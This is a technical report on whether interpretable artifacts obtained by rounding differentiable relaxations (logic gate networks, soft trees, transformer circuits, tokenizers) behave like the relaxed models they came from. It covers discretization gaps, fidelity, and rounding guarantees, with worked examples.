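# Do interpretable programs and structures found by differentiable relaxation behave as optimized?

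## What is a differentiable relaxation, and how is it rounded?

A differentiable relaxation is a continuous version of a discrete choice, built so that gradient descent can adjust it. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how the loss (a number that measures the model's error) changes when each parameter changes slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A discrete choice, such as which instruction goes on a given line of a program, can't be changed in small steps. Researchers therefore train a relaxed model, in which each choice is a blend of several options, and afterwards replace each blend with a single option. This replacement is called rounding (or discretization), and the result is the rounded artifact.

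Artifacts made this way include logic circuits, decision trees, if-else programs for control tasks, Python programs extracted from transformers (the architecture behind large language models), cause-and-effect graphs, and neural network designs. They also include what interpretability researchers call circuits, which are small parts of a network said to carry out a particular behavior.

### Why people want the discrete object

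The most obvious reason to want a program is that people can read it. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) trains programs that act as controllers. One balances a pole on a simulated cart with a single line: push left if −0.16 − 0.31·f₀ − 2.1·f₁ − 6.6·f₂ − 2.3·f₃ is above zero, otherwise push right. The four f's are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. That line earns the maximum score on the task, and anyone can check by hand what it does in a given state.

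Decision trees have the same appeal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives the example of a tree for bank credit decisions, trained on simulated data. It refuses anyone who already has a loan, then anyone whose balance is under 10,354.5, and approves the rest only if they are older than 26.5. A refused applicant could see exactly which test they failed.

Programmers can also use their existing tools on discrete objects. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) convert specially constrained transformers into Python, so that a person can set breakpoints in an ordinary debugger and trace an error to the line that causes it.

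Discreteness also helps with formal verification, which requires more than a readable program. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, translate a finished logic circuit into a Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. To test fairness, they encode two copies of the circuit and have the solver search for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, where the circuit is confident about the first and labels the second differently. If the solver shows that no such pair exists, the circuit is fair in that sense on every possible input. Within an eight-hour limit, the solver settled every model except the networks with more than 100 gates per layer for one credit dataset. The proof applies to the Boolean circuit and does not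 automatically carry over to the blended network that gradient descent trained.

Speed matters too, and it was the original motive for these networks. The rounded networks in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core because they consist only of logic gates.

### Why gradient descent needs a blend

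Suppose each gate in a network of logic gates computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits. Swapping one gate for another can improve the network, but an AND gate can't be changed gradually into an OR gate.

Basing the choice on continuous numbers, such as a score for each gate with the highest score winning, does not give a useful gradient. A slight change in the scores almost always leaves the winner, and therefore the loss, unchanged. At rare points the winner switches and the loss jumps. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) describes the same situation for route planning, where a small change to the distances on a map usually leaves the best tour unchanged but occasionally alters it drastically. The paper stresses that the gradient exists almost everywhere but is zero.

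Trying every combination is infeasible at any useful size. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a logic network for handwritten digits with six layers of 64,000 gates has 16 to the power 384,000 possible assignments, or about 10 to the power 462,382. Some search methods need no gradient, but they have drawbacks. Petersen and colleagues note that evolutionary training works for small logic networks but becomes infeasible for larger ones. For programs, the usual method is to mutate a random program and keep what scores better. Hu and colleagues point out that this discards the experience collected while testing each candidate. Classical decision-tree algorithms pick one split at a time, and Marton objects that a split that looks best locally can lead to a poor tree.

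Relaxation avoids the flat loss by letting every option contribute to the output. In a logic gate network this takes two changes, which Petersen and colleagues introduced together. First, signals may take any value between 0 and 1, and each gate becomes a formula that matches its truth table when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, becomes a + b − 2ab. Second, each neuron computes all 16 gates and outputs their weighted average. The weights make training possible, since the formulas alone contain nothing to adjust.

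The weights come from the softmax function. Each gate i has a trainable score θᵢ, called a logit, and its weight is

qᵢ = exp(θᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ/τ).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The neuron's output is the softmax mixture Σᵢ qᵢ·gᵢ(a, b), where gᵢ is the formula for gate i. Now a small change in a logit does change the output, at a rate of

(qᵢ/τ) × (output of gate i − output of the mixture).

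If a higher output would reduce the loss, gradient descent raises the logits of the gates that output more than the current average and lowers the others.

The temperature, τ, controls how blended the choice is. At high temperatures the weights are nearly equal, and as τ falls towards zero, the gate with the largest logit takes nearly all the weight. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, a software library of such substitutes, treat temperature as a trade-off, because a larger value gives more useful gradients but a smaller one stays closer to the hard operation. They also show that the same method works for operations other than choosing a gate. To pick the largest of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, an ordinary program returns the third entry. Their soft version assigns the three entries weights of 0.004, 0.042 and 0.953 and returns the weighted average, 0.78, which is close to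 0.8 but is not one of the entries.

### Masks, soft branches and soft trees

Many choices have only two options, such as keeping or dropping an edge, or going left or right. The softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−θ/τ)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the logit θ increases. A mask is a number of this kind that sets the degree to which part of a network is kept.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use masks to search for a subset of a language model's connections that reproduces its behavior on a task. They freeze the model's weights and give each connection a mask z. They also run an altered prompt that has a different correct answer, for example because a name has been changed. The receiving component gets z times the signal from the real prompt plus (1 − z) times the signal from the altered one. The connection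 is intact at z = 1 and cut at z = 0. At z = 0.5, the component receives an even mixture of signals from two prompts, which never happens when the model runs normally.

Their masks are slightly more complex than a bare sigmoid. They add random noise during training, stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and then clip it to between 0 and 1, so that a mask can be exactly 0 or 1. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes a similar noisy sigmoid with a temperature, applied to both individual weights and connections.

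In a soft decision tree, every test is a sigmoid, so an applicant whose balance is just over the limit might go 55% down one branch and 45% down the other. The tree multiplies these shares along each path and uses the products as weights to average the predictions of all the leaves. This replaces the flat regions of a hard tree with a smooth function. The if-else programs of Hu and colleagues relax both the conditions and the choice of branches. A sigmoid sets how far each condition holds in the current state, and separate probabilities, which do not depend on the state, determine how far each branch is included in the program.

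### The two usual rounding rules

After training, a relaxed choice among several options is usually rounded by argmax, which keeps the option with the largest weight and discards the rest. Petersen and colleagues used argmax in 2022, and Gerlach (2026) still calls it the standard procedure in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. It rounds each neuron separately and uses only the weights, without measuring how rounding changes the loss. Friedman and colleagues likewise take the most probable value of every discrete weight before printing the model as Python code.

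Masks and scores between 0 and 1 are usually rounded to 1 if they are above a threshold and to 0 if they are below it. One half is the natural threshold, and Bhaskar and colleagues mention it as an example, but other values are possible. *IBCircuit* (2026) sets the threshold just high enough to keep no more parts than the user wants in the circuit. *Mask2Cause* (2026), which infers graphs of cause and effect from time series, keeps the top 30% of its edges when the true graph is known to contain 30% of the possible ones. For real data, where that figure is unknown, it separates the scores into two clusters. The same trained scores can therefore produce different graphs, depending on how the threshold is chosen after training.

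Some methods also make hard or nearly hard choices during training. The Gumbel-Softmax draws random samples that are nearly discrete. The straight-through estimator uses the hard choice to compute outputs and a soft one to compute gradients. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses the straight-through approach for its masks.

### One neuron, worked through

After training, a neuron might have weights of 0.40 for AND, 0.35 for OR and 0.25 for XOR, with negligible weight on the other 13 gates.

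| Inputs | AND (0.40) | OR (0.35) | XOR (0.25) | Mixture | Mixture cut at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last column is the truth table of OR. Argmax nevertheless labels the neuron AND, which has the largest weight at 0.40 but differs from OR on two of the four inputs. This happens because OR and XOR both output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and together they hold 0.60 of the weight, but each has less weight than AND. OR is also the nearest gate to the mixture when the distances are summed over the four rows, with a total of 1.05, compared with 1.45 for AND and 1.55 for XOR.

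In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) give a very similar example. Their neuron puts a weight of 0.4 on "copy the first input", 0.3 on "copy the second input" and 0.3 on OR. For inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR, but argmax picks "copy the first input". They attribute this to the heavy overlap among the 16 gates, since argmax suits options that are exclusive and independent. They propose training four numbers per neuron, one for each row of the truth table, and rounding each at one half. Applied to the mixture in the table, that rule returns OR.

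Lowering the temperature after training does not rescue the AND label in the way one might hope. Suppose the weights above belong to τ = 1. With the same logits at τ = 0.25, AND has a weight of about 0.58 and the mixture outputs about 0.42 on 01 and 10, so a cut at one half now gives AND. The mixture and the label agree, but only because the mixture has become a different function. The switch happens at a temperature of about 0.38. (Annealing lowers the temperature while training continues, so the logits have a chance to respond.)

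Whether AND or OR is the better label depends on the rest of the network, because the relaxed neuron passes 0.60 to the next layer, not 1. Suppose two neurons like this one receive the same inputs and both feed an AND gate. That gate outputs 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 on 01 and about 0.56 on 11, so with a threshold of one half, the group of three behaves as AND. Labeling the two neurons AND reproduces this behavior, but labeling them OR does not. If they feed an OR gate instead, the group outputs 0.84 on 01, and OR becomes the label that reproduces its behavior. Neither argmax nor the four-number rule takes the rest of the network into account.

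The neuron in the table shows that the procedure allows a mismatch between the trained mixture and the rounded gate, but not how often one occurs. Petersen and colleagues observed that most of their trained neurons settled on one gate, and that rounding lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by less than 0.1%. Yousefi and colleagues report that the mismatch can lower the accuracy of such networks by 3%. Gradient descent lowered the loss of the mixture, but a person then reads AND. Does what the person reads behave like what was optimized?

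## What would it mean for the rounded result to be faithful?

Calling a rounded artifact faithful can mean any of four things. The most modest claim is that it scores as well on the task as the relaxed model did. A stricter claim is that the two give the same output on every input. A third is that the artifact is the best discrete object of its kind, which compares it with other discrete objects rather than with the relaxed model. The fourth is that it shows how a separate model works, while that model keeps running.

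These claims mostly don't imply one another. An artifact that gives the relaxed model's answer on every input must have the same accuracy, but if that model was badly trained, the artifact could be much worse than the best discrete object. The best discrete object may also disagree with the relaxed model on many inputs.

Interpretability researchers usually use "faithful" to describe how well an explanation matches a model's inner workings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that convinces a judge that a defendant will reoffend but misstates how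 the model reached that prediction. Readers can make the same mistake with short programs and small trees, assuming they are faithful because they are easy to follow.

Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines it as how accurately an interpretable model imitates a black box, judged against the black box's outputs rather than the correct answers. Usage varies, though. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness itself as closeness of outputs whenever an explanation can produce them. In this report, fidelity means agreement on outputs.

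### Replacements and descriptions

Which claim matters depends on how people use the artifact. It is a replacement if they run it in place of the relaxed model, and a description if they only read it while a different model keeps running. The logic circuits of Petersen and colleagues are replacements, since the processor executes the rounded gates instead of the mixtures. The circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues find in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, are descriptions, since nobody uses them to write text.

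The same model can serve as an explanation of another model or as the predictor itself. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) trains a proxy with 50,000 parameters to imitate a network with 6 million. It adds that some people might prefer to discard the network and predict with the proxy, whose explanations would then be faithful by design. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for this kind of replacement in courts and hospitals, reasoning that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original.

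When the rounded program replaces the relaxed model, the program people read is the one that runs, so there is no separate model to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is still a claim that someone has to verify. If the claim holds, the important questions are how well the program scores and whether a better one exists. Agreement with the relaxed model matters mainly when somebody wants to apply evidence about that model to the rounded program. If a bank audited the relaxed model for fairness and then deployed the rounded program, the audit would not cover the inputs on which the two differ.

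A description of a model, unlike a replacement for it, should be wrong wherever the model is wrong, so a high score on the task doesn't show that the description is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers at all when testing faithfulness. *Faithful to What?* (2025) shows that a good description of a network's outputs can be a poor replacement for the network. Its linear stand-ins closely matched the outputs of neural networks but predicted the data less well than the networks did, and in some cases less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

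Finding a circuit with masks involves three models: the original language model, the relaxed model with fractional masks, and the rounded circuit. People read the circuit to learn about the original model, so those are the two to compare. The discretization gap instead compares the circuit with the relaxed model. A circuit could lose nothing in rounding and still describe the original badly if the relaxed model already behaved differently from the original.

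### Four gaps between four risks

For replacements, Gerlach separates the ways a rounded network can end up worse than necessary. The analysis compares the risk (the average loss over the whole population of possible data) of the trained relaxed network, its rounded version, the best possible relaxed network and the best possible discrete network.

| Gap | Definition | Sign | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|---|
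| Training gap | trained relaxed − best relaxed | zero or positive | 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03 |
| Relaxation gap | best relaxed − best discrete | zero or negative | 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08 |
| Discretization gap | rounded − trained relaxed | either | 0.26 − 0.15 = 0.11 |
| Discrete optimality gap (sum of the other three) | rounded − best discrete | zero or positive | 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 |

The training gap can't be negative because no relaxed network has lower risk than the best one. The relaxation gap can't be positive because the relaxed networks include every discrete network. Putting all the weight on one gate at each neuron turns the mixture into that gate. Adding the three gaps cancels the two relaxed risks and leaves the rounded network's risk minus that of the best discrete network.

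In the made-up example, rounding raises the risk by 0.11, but the best choice of gates would avoid only 0.06 of that increase. Even the best discrete network has a risk 0.05 higher than the trained relaxed network, so no rounding rule could avoid the rest. Someone who sees only the discretization gap would overestimate how badly the gates were chosen.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose training had gone worse, so that the relaxed network had a risk of 0.26, and rounding left that unchanged. The discretization gap would be zero and the rounded network would still be 0.06 worse than the best discrete one. (Gerlach proves that such a shortfall can persist even when every neuron is almost certain of its gate.)

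Rounding can also improve a network. The mixture in the neuron from the previous section outputs 0, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and argmax turns it into AND. If the task is to compute AND, the mixture has an average squared error of about 0.20 and the rounded gate has none, so the discretization gap is −0.20. If the task is to compute OR, with the same weights and rounding rule, the mixture's error is about 0.10 and the rounded gate's is 0.50, so the gap is +0.40.

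Researchers can measure the discretization gap with just two models and some test data. The discrete optimality gap is much harder to measure because it depends on the risk of the best discrete network, and nobody can search all the assignments of a large network. Researchers can still find a lower bound for it. If they found a discrete network with a risk of 0.22 in the example, the gap would be at least 0.04. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the gap is small.

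### Selection and computation

The discretization gap itself has two sources. Rounding replaces a mixture of gates with a single gate, and it also replaces that gate's continuous formula with a true Boolean operation. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, separates them by measuring accuracy at a halfway point, where each neuron has only its top gate but still uses the formula:

total gap = (accuracy as trained − accuracy halfway) + (accuracy halfway − accuracy fully rounded).

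Kim calls the first bracket the selection gap and the second the computation gap. Because these are accuracies, Kim subtracts in the opposite order from Gerlach, but in both schemes a positive discretization gap means that rounding made performance worse. Rounding can change the loss without changing the accuracy. For example, if it lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer remains correct, but the usual logarithmic loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51.

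The selection gap arises because a mixture of gates may produce a useful value, such as 0.60, when none of the gates does well alone, and argmax then keeps only one of them. Kim calls this use of a mixture hedging.

The computation gap comes from inputs between 0 and 1. If two gray pixels each have a value of 0.6, the formula for AND gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The Boolean version first rounds each pixel to 1, so it outputs 1. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the formula matches the gate's truth table and returns exactly 0 or 1. Every later layer therefore also receives binary inputs, and the computation gap is zero.

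Otherwise, how much it matters depends on the data. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kim calculates that the formula and the Boolean gate differ by 0.25 on average for gates that copy or negate one input, about 0.22 for AND and OR, and about 0.17 for XOR. The problem is much smaller for handwritten digits, since 91.3% of the pixels in the standard MNIST dataset are below 0.1 or above 0.9. Networks that used a single gate per neuron during training, and so had no selection gap, lost only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST.

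Kim's description of the computation gap as irreducible and the same for every training method is a little too strong. In other experiments, Kim removes the gap by converting the pixels to 0 or 1 before training. Two methods that produce different gates could also lose different amounts of accuracy.

### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose the relaxed model and its rounded artifact are each right on 90 of 100 inputs. They might fail on the same 10, but if they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that the share of inputs on which any two classifiers disagree is at most the sum of their error rates.

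A slight rise in accuracy doesn't show that the rounded result is faithful either. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) calculates that two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of inputs.

The rule also means that equal accuracy guarantees much more agreement between two networks on easy tasks. Kim's best networks correctly classify about 98% of handwritten digits and 58% of the small color photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Two digit classifiers at that level can disagree on at most 4% of images, while two photograph classifiers can disagree on up to 84%.

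Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeatedly trained one kind of network on CIFAR-10, varying the random starting point and the order of the data. The runs all had an accuracy of about 91.7%, but two of them typically classified 8% of images differently, roughly half the maximum the rule allows.

Those networks came from separate runs, whereas a rounded artifact comes directly from its relaxed model, so the two might agree more closely. The nearest large body of evidence concerns quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Quantization is also a kind of rounding, but it changes every weight slightly, whereas rounding a relaxed model discards all options but one. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original language models', but up to 13.6% of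 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which kept 8 bits per weight, avoided large numbers of these changes.

Accuracy barely moved because nearly as many answers flipped from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This balance is surprising, since a disturbance should spoil right answers more easily than it repairs wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues traced it to the model's margin, the lead of its top answer over the runner-up. Wrong answers had smaller margins, so they changed more readily. In one 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits, 13.2% of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice exam changed, against 5.0% of the right ones. Each question had only three other options, so a fair share of the changed wrong answers became right.

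The flips indicated real damage, since the compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals on open-ended conversations. Flips also understate the disagreement, because they leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting those changes raised the total by 20–40%.

So anyone who needs the artifact to act like the relaxed model should compare their outputs input by input. The agreement rate should then be compared with a baseline, because accurate models can agree often even when neither is a copy of the other. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. The paper studies distillation, in which a "student" network learns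 to imitate a "teacher". As a control, they train another student from an independent teacher and check whether it agrees with the original teacher just as often. The same control would suit rounding. An artifact should agree with its own relaxed model clearly more often than an artifact from a separate training run does.

An average can also hide where the disagreements occur. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested simplified versions of transformers trained on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on new kinds. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and sometimes only the simplified version did. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree, and separately for different regions of the input space, which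 seems right. A single percentage from a standard test set is weak support for a description that people will rely on in unusual cases.

### Same outputs, different workings

Even if the rounded result matched the relaxed model on every output, it might use a different mechanism. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation could imitate the model quite accurately with a rule about race, which the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises the same concern about stand-ins for large networks. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in, the original network may still have one.

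*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses three increasingly strict tests of whether one language model can stand in for another. The first is whether the models make similar predictions, the second is whether removing the same pieces of the input has similar effects, and the third is whether the models share internal mechanisms.

Rounded artifacts have an advantage here because their parts correspond to parts of the relaxed model. But the correspondence can fail even when the outputs match. In the earlier example, two copies of the neuron that argmax labels AND feed an AND gate, and the final output is cut at one half. The relaxed and rounded groups give the same answer on all four inputs. If one of the two neurons is held at 1 and the input is 01, the other neuron in the relaxed group outputs 0.60, so the final gate outputs 0.60 and the answer is 1. In the rounded group, the other neuron outputs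 0, so the answer is 0. Someone relying on the labels would predict the output correctly for every input but get the result of this intervention wrong.

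## When does mathematics guarantee that rounding is harmless?

For some relaxed problems, rounding by a particular procedure provably can't make the result worse. The proof requires a certain relationship between the relaxed loss and the losses of the discrete objects. Networks of blended gates usually don't satisfy this requirement.

### Integrality gaps

Much of the theory of rounding comes from integer programming, the search for the best solution in whole numbers. Allowing fractions often makes such a problem much easier to solve, and the integrality gap is the difference between the best fractional score and the best whole-number score. *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (Aguilera Moreno, 2026) describes this gap in meal planning as the nutritional loss from needing 2 eggs instead of 1.7. The integrality gap is the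 relaxation gap from the previous section with the sign reversed, and it is often expressed as a proportion of the fractional score.

Suppose a museum has three corridors that form a triangle, and a guard at a corner can watch the two corridors that meet there. The museum needs two guards to watch all three corridors. If fractional guards were allowed and each corridor needed a total of one guard at its two ends, half a guard at each corner would be enough, for a total of 1.5. The difference of 0.5 is the integrality gap, and no rounding rule can avoid it. Rounding the halves up gives three guards, one more than necessary, while rounding them down leaves every corridor unwatched.

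No whole-number solution can be better than the best fractional one, just as no discrete network can have a lower risk than the best relaxed one, so the fractional optimum is a useful benchmark even before rounding. Tempus, Whittington and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations*, apply this to tokenizers, which split text into the pieces that a language model reads. They want a vocabulary of limited size that splits a dataset into as few pieces as possible. Their relaxation lets a piece be partly in the vocabulary, and they round the result in three ways. At common vocabulary sizes, the tokenizers they tested were within 1% of the fractional optimum, and therefore within 1% of the best possible vocabulary.

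This certificate requires the true minimum of the relaxed problem. Standard solvers can find it for a linear program like this one, but gradient descent might not find it for a neural network. A badly trained relaxed network can have a higher loss than the best discrete one, so its loss is not necessarily a lower bound.

A small integrality gap also doesn't make every rounding rule safe. Aguilera Moreno compared rounding a fractional meal plan with solving for whole servings from the start. Solving for whole servings gave a better meal in 66% of cases and never a worse one.

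### Rounding one choice at a time

One combination of relaxation and rounding rule does have a guarantee. Suppose there are n choices, each 0 or 1, and f(x) is the loss of the discrete object with choices x. The relaxed model has a number pᵢ between 0 and 1 for each choice. To round at random, flip a separate biased coin for each choice, so that choice i becomes 1 with probability pᵢ. The expected loss is

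F(p) = Σₓ f(x) · Πᵢ pᵢ^xᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ combinations. This function F is the multilinear extension of f. It equals f whenever every pᵢ is 0 or 1, and it changes along a straight line when one pᵢ varies and the others stay fixed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation*, point out that every function of binary choices has such an extension.

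F has no integrality gap, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (Cen, Ebler and Fong, 2026) relies on this in a solver for problems that combine logical conditions with inequalities. The solver's relaxed objective can reach a known minimum value only if some assignment satisfies all the conditions. Gradient descent may still stop at a worse point, so the solver checks the rounded assignment and reports "unknown" if it doesn't satisfy them.

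The method of conditional expectations turns a fractional p into a discrete object. It calculates F with the first choice set to 0 and again with it set to 1, keeps whichever gives the lower value, and moves on to the second choice with the first one fixed. The proof that this never raises the expected loss takes a few lines. Because F is a straight line in p₁,

F(p) = (1 − p₁) · F(0, p₂, …, pₙ) + p₁ · F(1, p₂, …, pₙ).

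The right-hand side is a weighted average of two values, so the lower of the two is at most F(p). Fixing the first choice at whichever of 0 or 1 gives the lower value therefore can't increase F. The same argument applies to each remaining choice in turn. Once every choice is 0 or 1, F equals f, so the final object has a loss of at most F(p).

For example, suppose there are two switches, and the loss is 0 if exactly one is on and 1 otherwise. The relaxed model has p = 0.6 for both. Random rounding turns both on with probability 0.36 and both off with probability 0.16, so F = 0.52.

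| Step | F if off | F if on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First switch | 0.4 | 0.6 | off |
| Second switch, with the first off | 1 | 0 | on |

The result has a loss of 0, whereas a threshold of one half turns both switches on, for a loss of 1. Recalculating after the first decision is also essential. At the starting point, turning either switch off gives a lower loss than turning it on, so deciding both at once would turn both off, and the loss would again be 1.

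The method guarantees a result at least as good as the average, but not necessarily the best one. Suppose both switches start at 0.5, and the loss is 0 with both off, 1 with only the second on, and 0.4 in the other two cases. The average loss is 0.45. It falls to 0.4 with the first switch on and rises to 0.5 with it off, so the method turns the first switch on and ends with a loss of 0.4, even though turning both off would give a loss of 0.

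### Training a network on the expected loss

Written out in full, F has 2ⁿ terms, so the method is practical only when F also has a shorter formula. Many problems on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, have one. An example is splitting the nodes into two groups to cut as many edges as possible, where an edge is cut if it joins nodes in different groups. If a fair coin decides each node's group, each edge has a one-half chance of being cut, so the expected number of cut edges is half the total. Placing the nodes one at a time by conditional expectation then finds a split that cuts at least half the edges.

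The mathematician Paul Erdős used averages of this kind to prove that certain objects must exist. In *Erdős Goes Neural*, Karalias and Loukas (2020) replace the fair coins with a neural network that takes a graph as input and outputs a separate probability for each node. The training loss is the expected cost of a random selection, plus a penalty for the chance that the selection breaks a rule. After training, they use conditional expectation to decide whether to select each node, starting with the most probable.

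One of their tasks is to find the largest clique, a set of nodes that all have edges to one another. In the unweighted version, the loss subtracts pᵢpⱼ for each pair of nodes with an edge and adds β·pᵢpⱼ for each pair without one, where β sets the size of the penalty. Each term multiplies the probabilities of two different nodes, so the loss is a multilinear extension, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of edges.

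As a comparison, they trained networks of the same design on two standard smooth relaxations and rounded them with a threshold of 0.5. On graphs from Twitter, the new method's cliques averaged 92–94% of the maximum size, depending on the time allowed. The comparison networks averaged 79% and 81%, counting only the cases where they produced a clique at all. In at least 78% of cases they did not, whereas the new method always did. (The experiment changed both the loss and the rounding rule, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.)

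The guarantee covers only the rounding step, so a weakly trained network can still produce poor solutions. On a set of harder artificial graphs, a simple greedy algorithm found cliques averaging 82% of the maximum size, compared with 79–80% for the trained network.

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the relaxation more cleanly by keeping the one-at-a-time rounding but replacing each probability p in the clique loss with sin(9πp/2), which is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1 but oscillates in between. The new loss agrees with the old one on every discrete selection, yet the average clique size on the Twitter graphs fell from 93% of the maximum to 77%. Some of the drop may come from training, since gradient descent can get stuck in the oscillations, but the result still shows that a relaxation can be exact at every discrete selection and lead to poor rounded results.

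They also prove that the relaxed loss doesn't have to equal the average, as long as it is concave in each choice while the others stay fixed. Concave means that the loss never dips below the straight line between any two points on its graph. The loss at one or both of the endpoints, 0 and 1, is then no higher than at the current value, so the proof still works with the relaxed loss in place of F. This helps when the true objective is slow to measure, as in circuit design, where a single evaluation can take hours. A neural network can learn to approximate the objective, and its designer can make that approximation concave in each choice.

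### Why blended networks lose the guarantee

A logic gate network with softmax mixtures doesn't compute F. It calculates the loss once, from the blended output, whereas F is the average of the losses from running each discrete network separately.

The order matters even for a single neuron. Suppose it outputs 0 or 1 with equal weight, the target is 0.5, and the loss is the squared error. The relaxed output is 0.5 and its loss is zero, but either discrete output has a loss of 0.25. The relaxed loss falls below the straight line between the loss values at 0 and 1, which violates Wang and colleagues' condition. Squared error and the usual logarithmic loss both curve this way, so they favor the hedging described in the previous section.

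Another mismatch appears when one neuron's output reaches a later gate by two routes. Suppose a neuron is 1 with probability one half and feeds both inputs of an AND gate. The relaxed pass gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In each discrete network, the gate's output equals the neuron's value, so the average output is 0.5. The formula ab gives the probability that two independent inputs are both 1, but these inputs are always equal. If one of them passed through a NOT gate first, the relaxed result would still be 0.25, while every discrete network would output 0.

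Gerlach gives a bound that covers both problems. When some gates are fixed and the rest are still uncertain, the expected loss over all the discrete ways to finish the network differs from the relaxed loss by at most L(V + P). V measures how much the outputs of those discrete networks vary, P is the distance between their average output and the relaxed output, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. The single neuron above has V = 0.5 and P = 0, while the neuron that feeds both inputs of the AND gate produces V = 0.5 and P = 0.25.

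If someone could calculate the conditional expectations, using them to round a logic network would still guarantee a result no worse than the average discrete network drawn at random from the trained gate probabilities. But each step requires averaging over every way to complete the network, and the number of completions grows exponentially with the number of gates.

### Bounding the change by the distance

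Another kind of guarantee needs no averages. A function is Lipschitz if its value can't change faster than some fixed rate K. If the relaxed loss has this property, then

|loss after rounding − loss before rounding| ≤ K × distance moved.

The distance can be the sum of the changes in all the choices. Rounding a mask from 0.98 to 1 moves it by 0.02, so rounding 100 such masks moves the model by 2. The bound is useful if the total distance is small and K is moderate. It becomes weak for large networks, where many tiny changes add up, and for long computations, where an early error can grow.

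Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, work out how errors grow in a relaxed version of the Atari 2600 game console. The processor must choose among 256 possible instructions, and the relaxed version blends their results using a softmax with temperature T. If the right instruction's score exceeds every other by at least Δ, the wrong ones have a total weight of at most 255·exp(−Δ/T). With Δ = 1, this bound is about 1.2% at T = 0.1 and less than one in a million at T = 0.05. Soft branches and soft memory reads add similar error terms.

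The error bound for N steps is the single-step bound times (L^N − 1)/(L − 1), where L is an upper limit on how much one step can magnify an earlier error. If L = 2, this factor is 1,023 after 10 steps and more than a million after 20. A low enough temperature can always offset this growth, but for a fixed L above 1, the temperature has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/N as the program gets longer. The theorem also assumes that every decision has a clear winner, because a tie leaves the blend mixed at any temperature.

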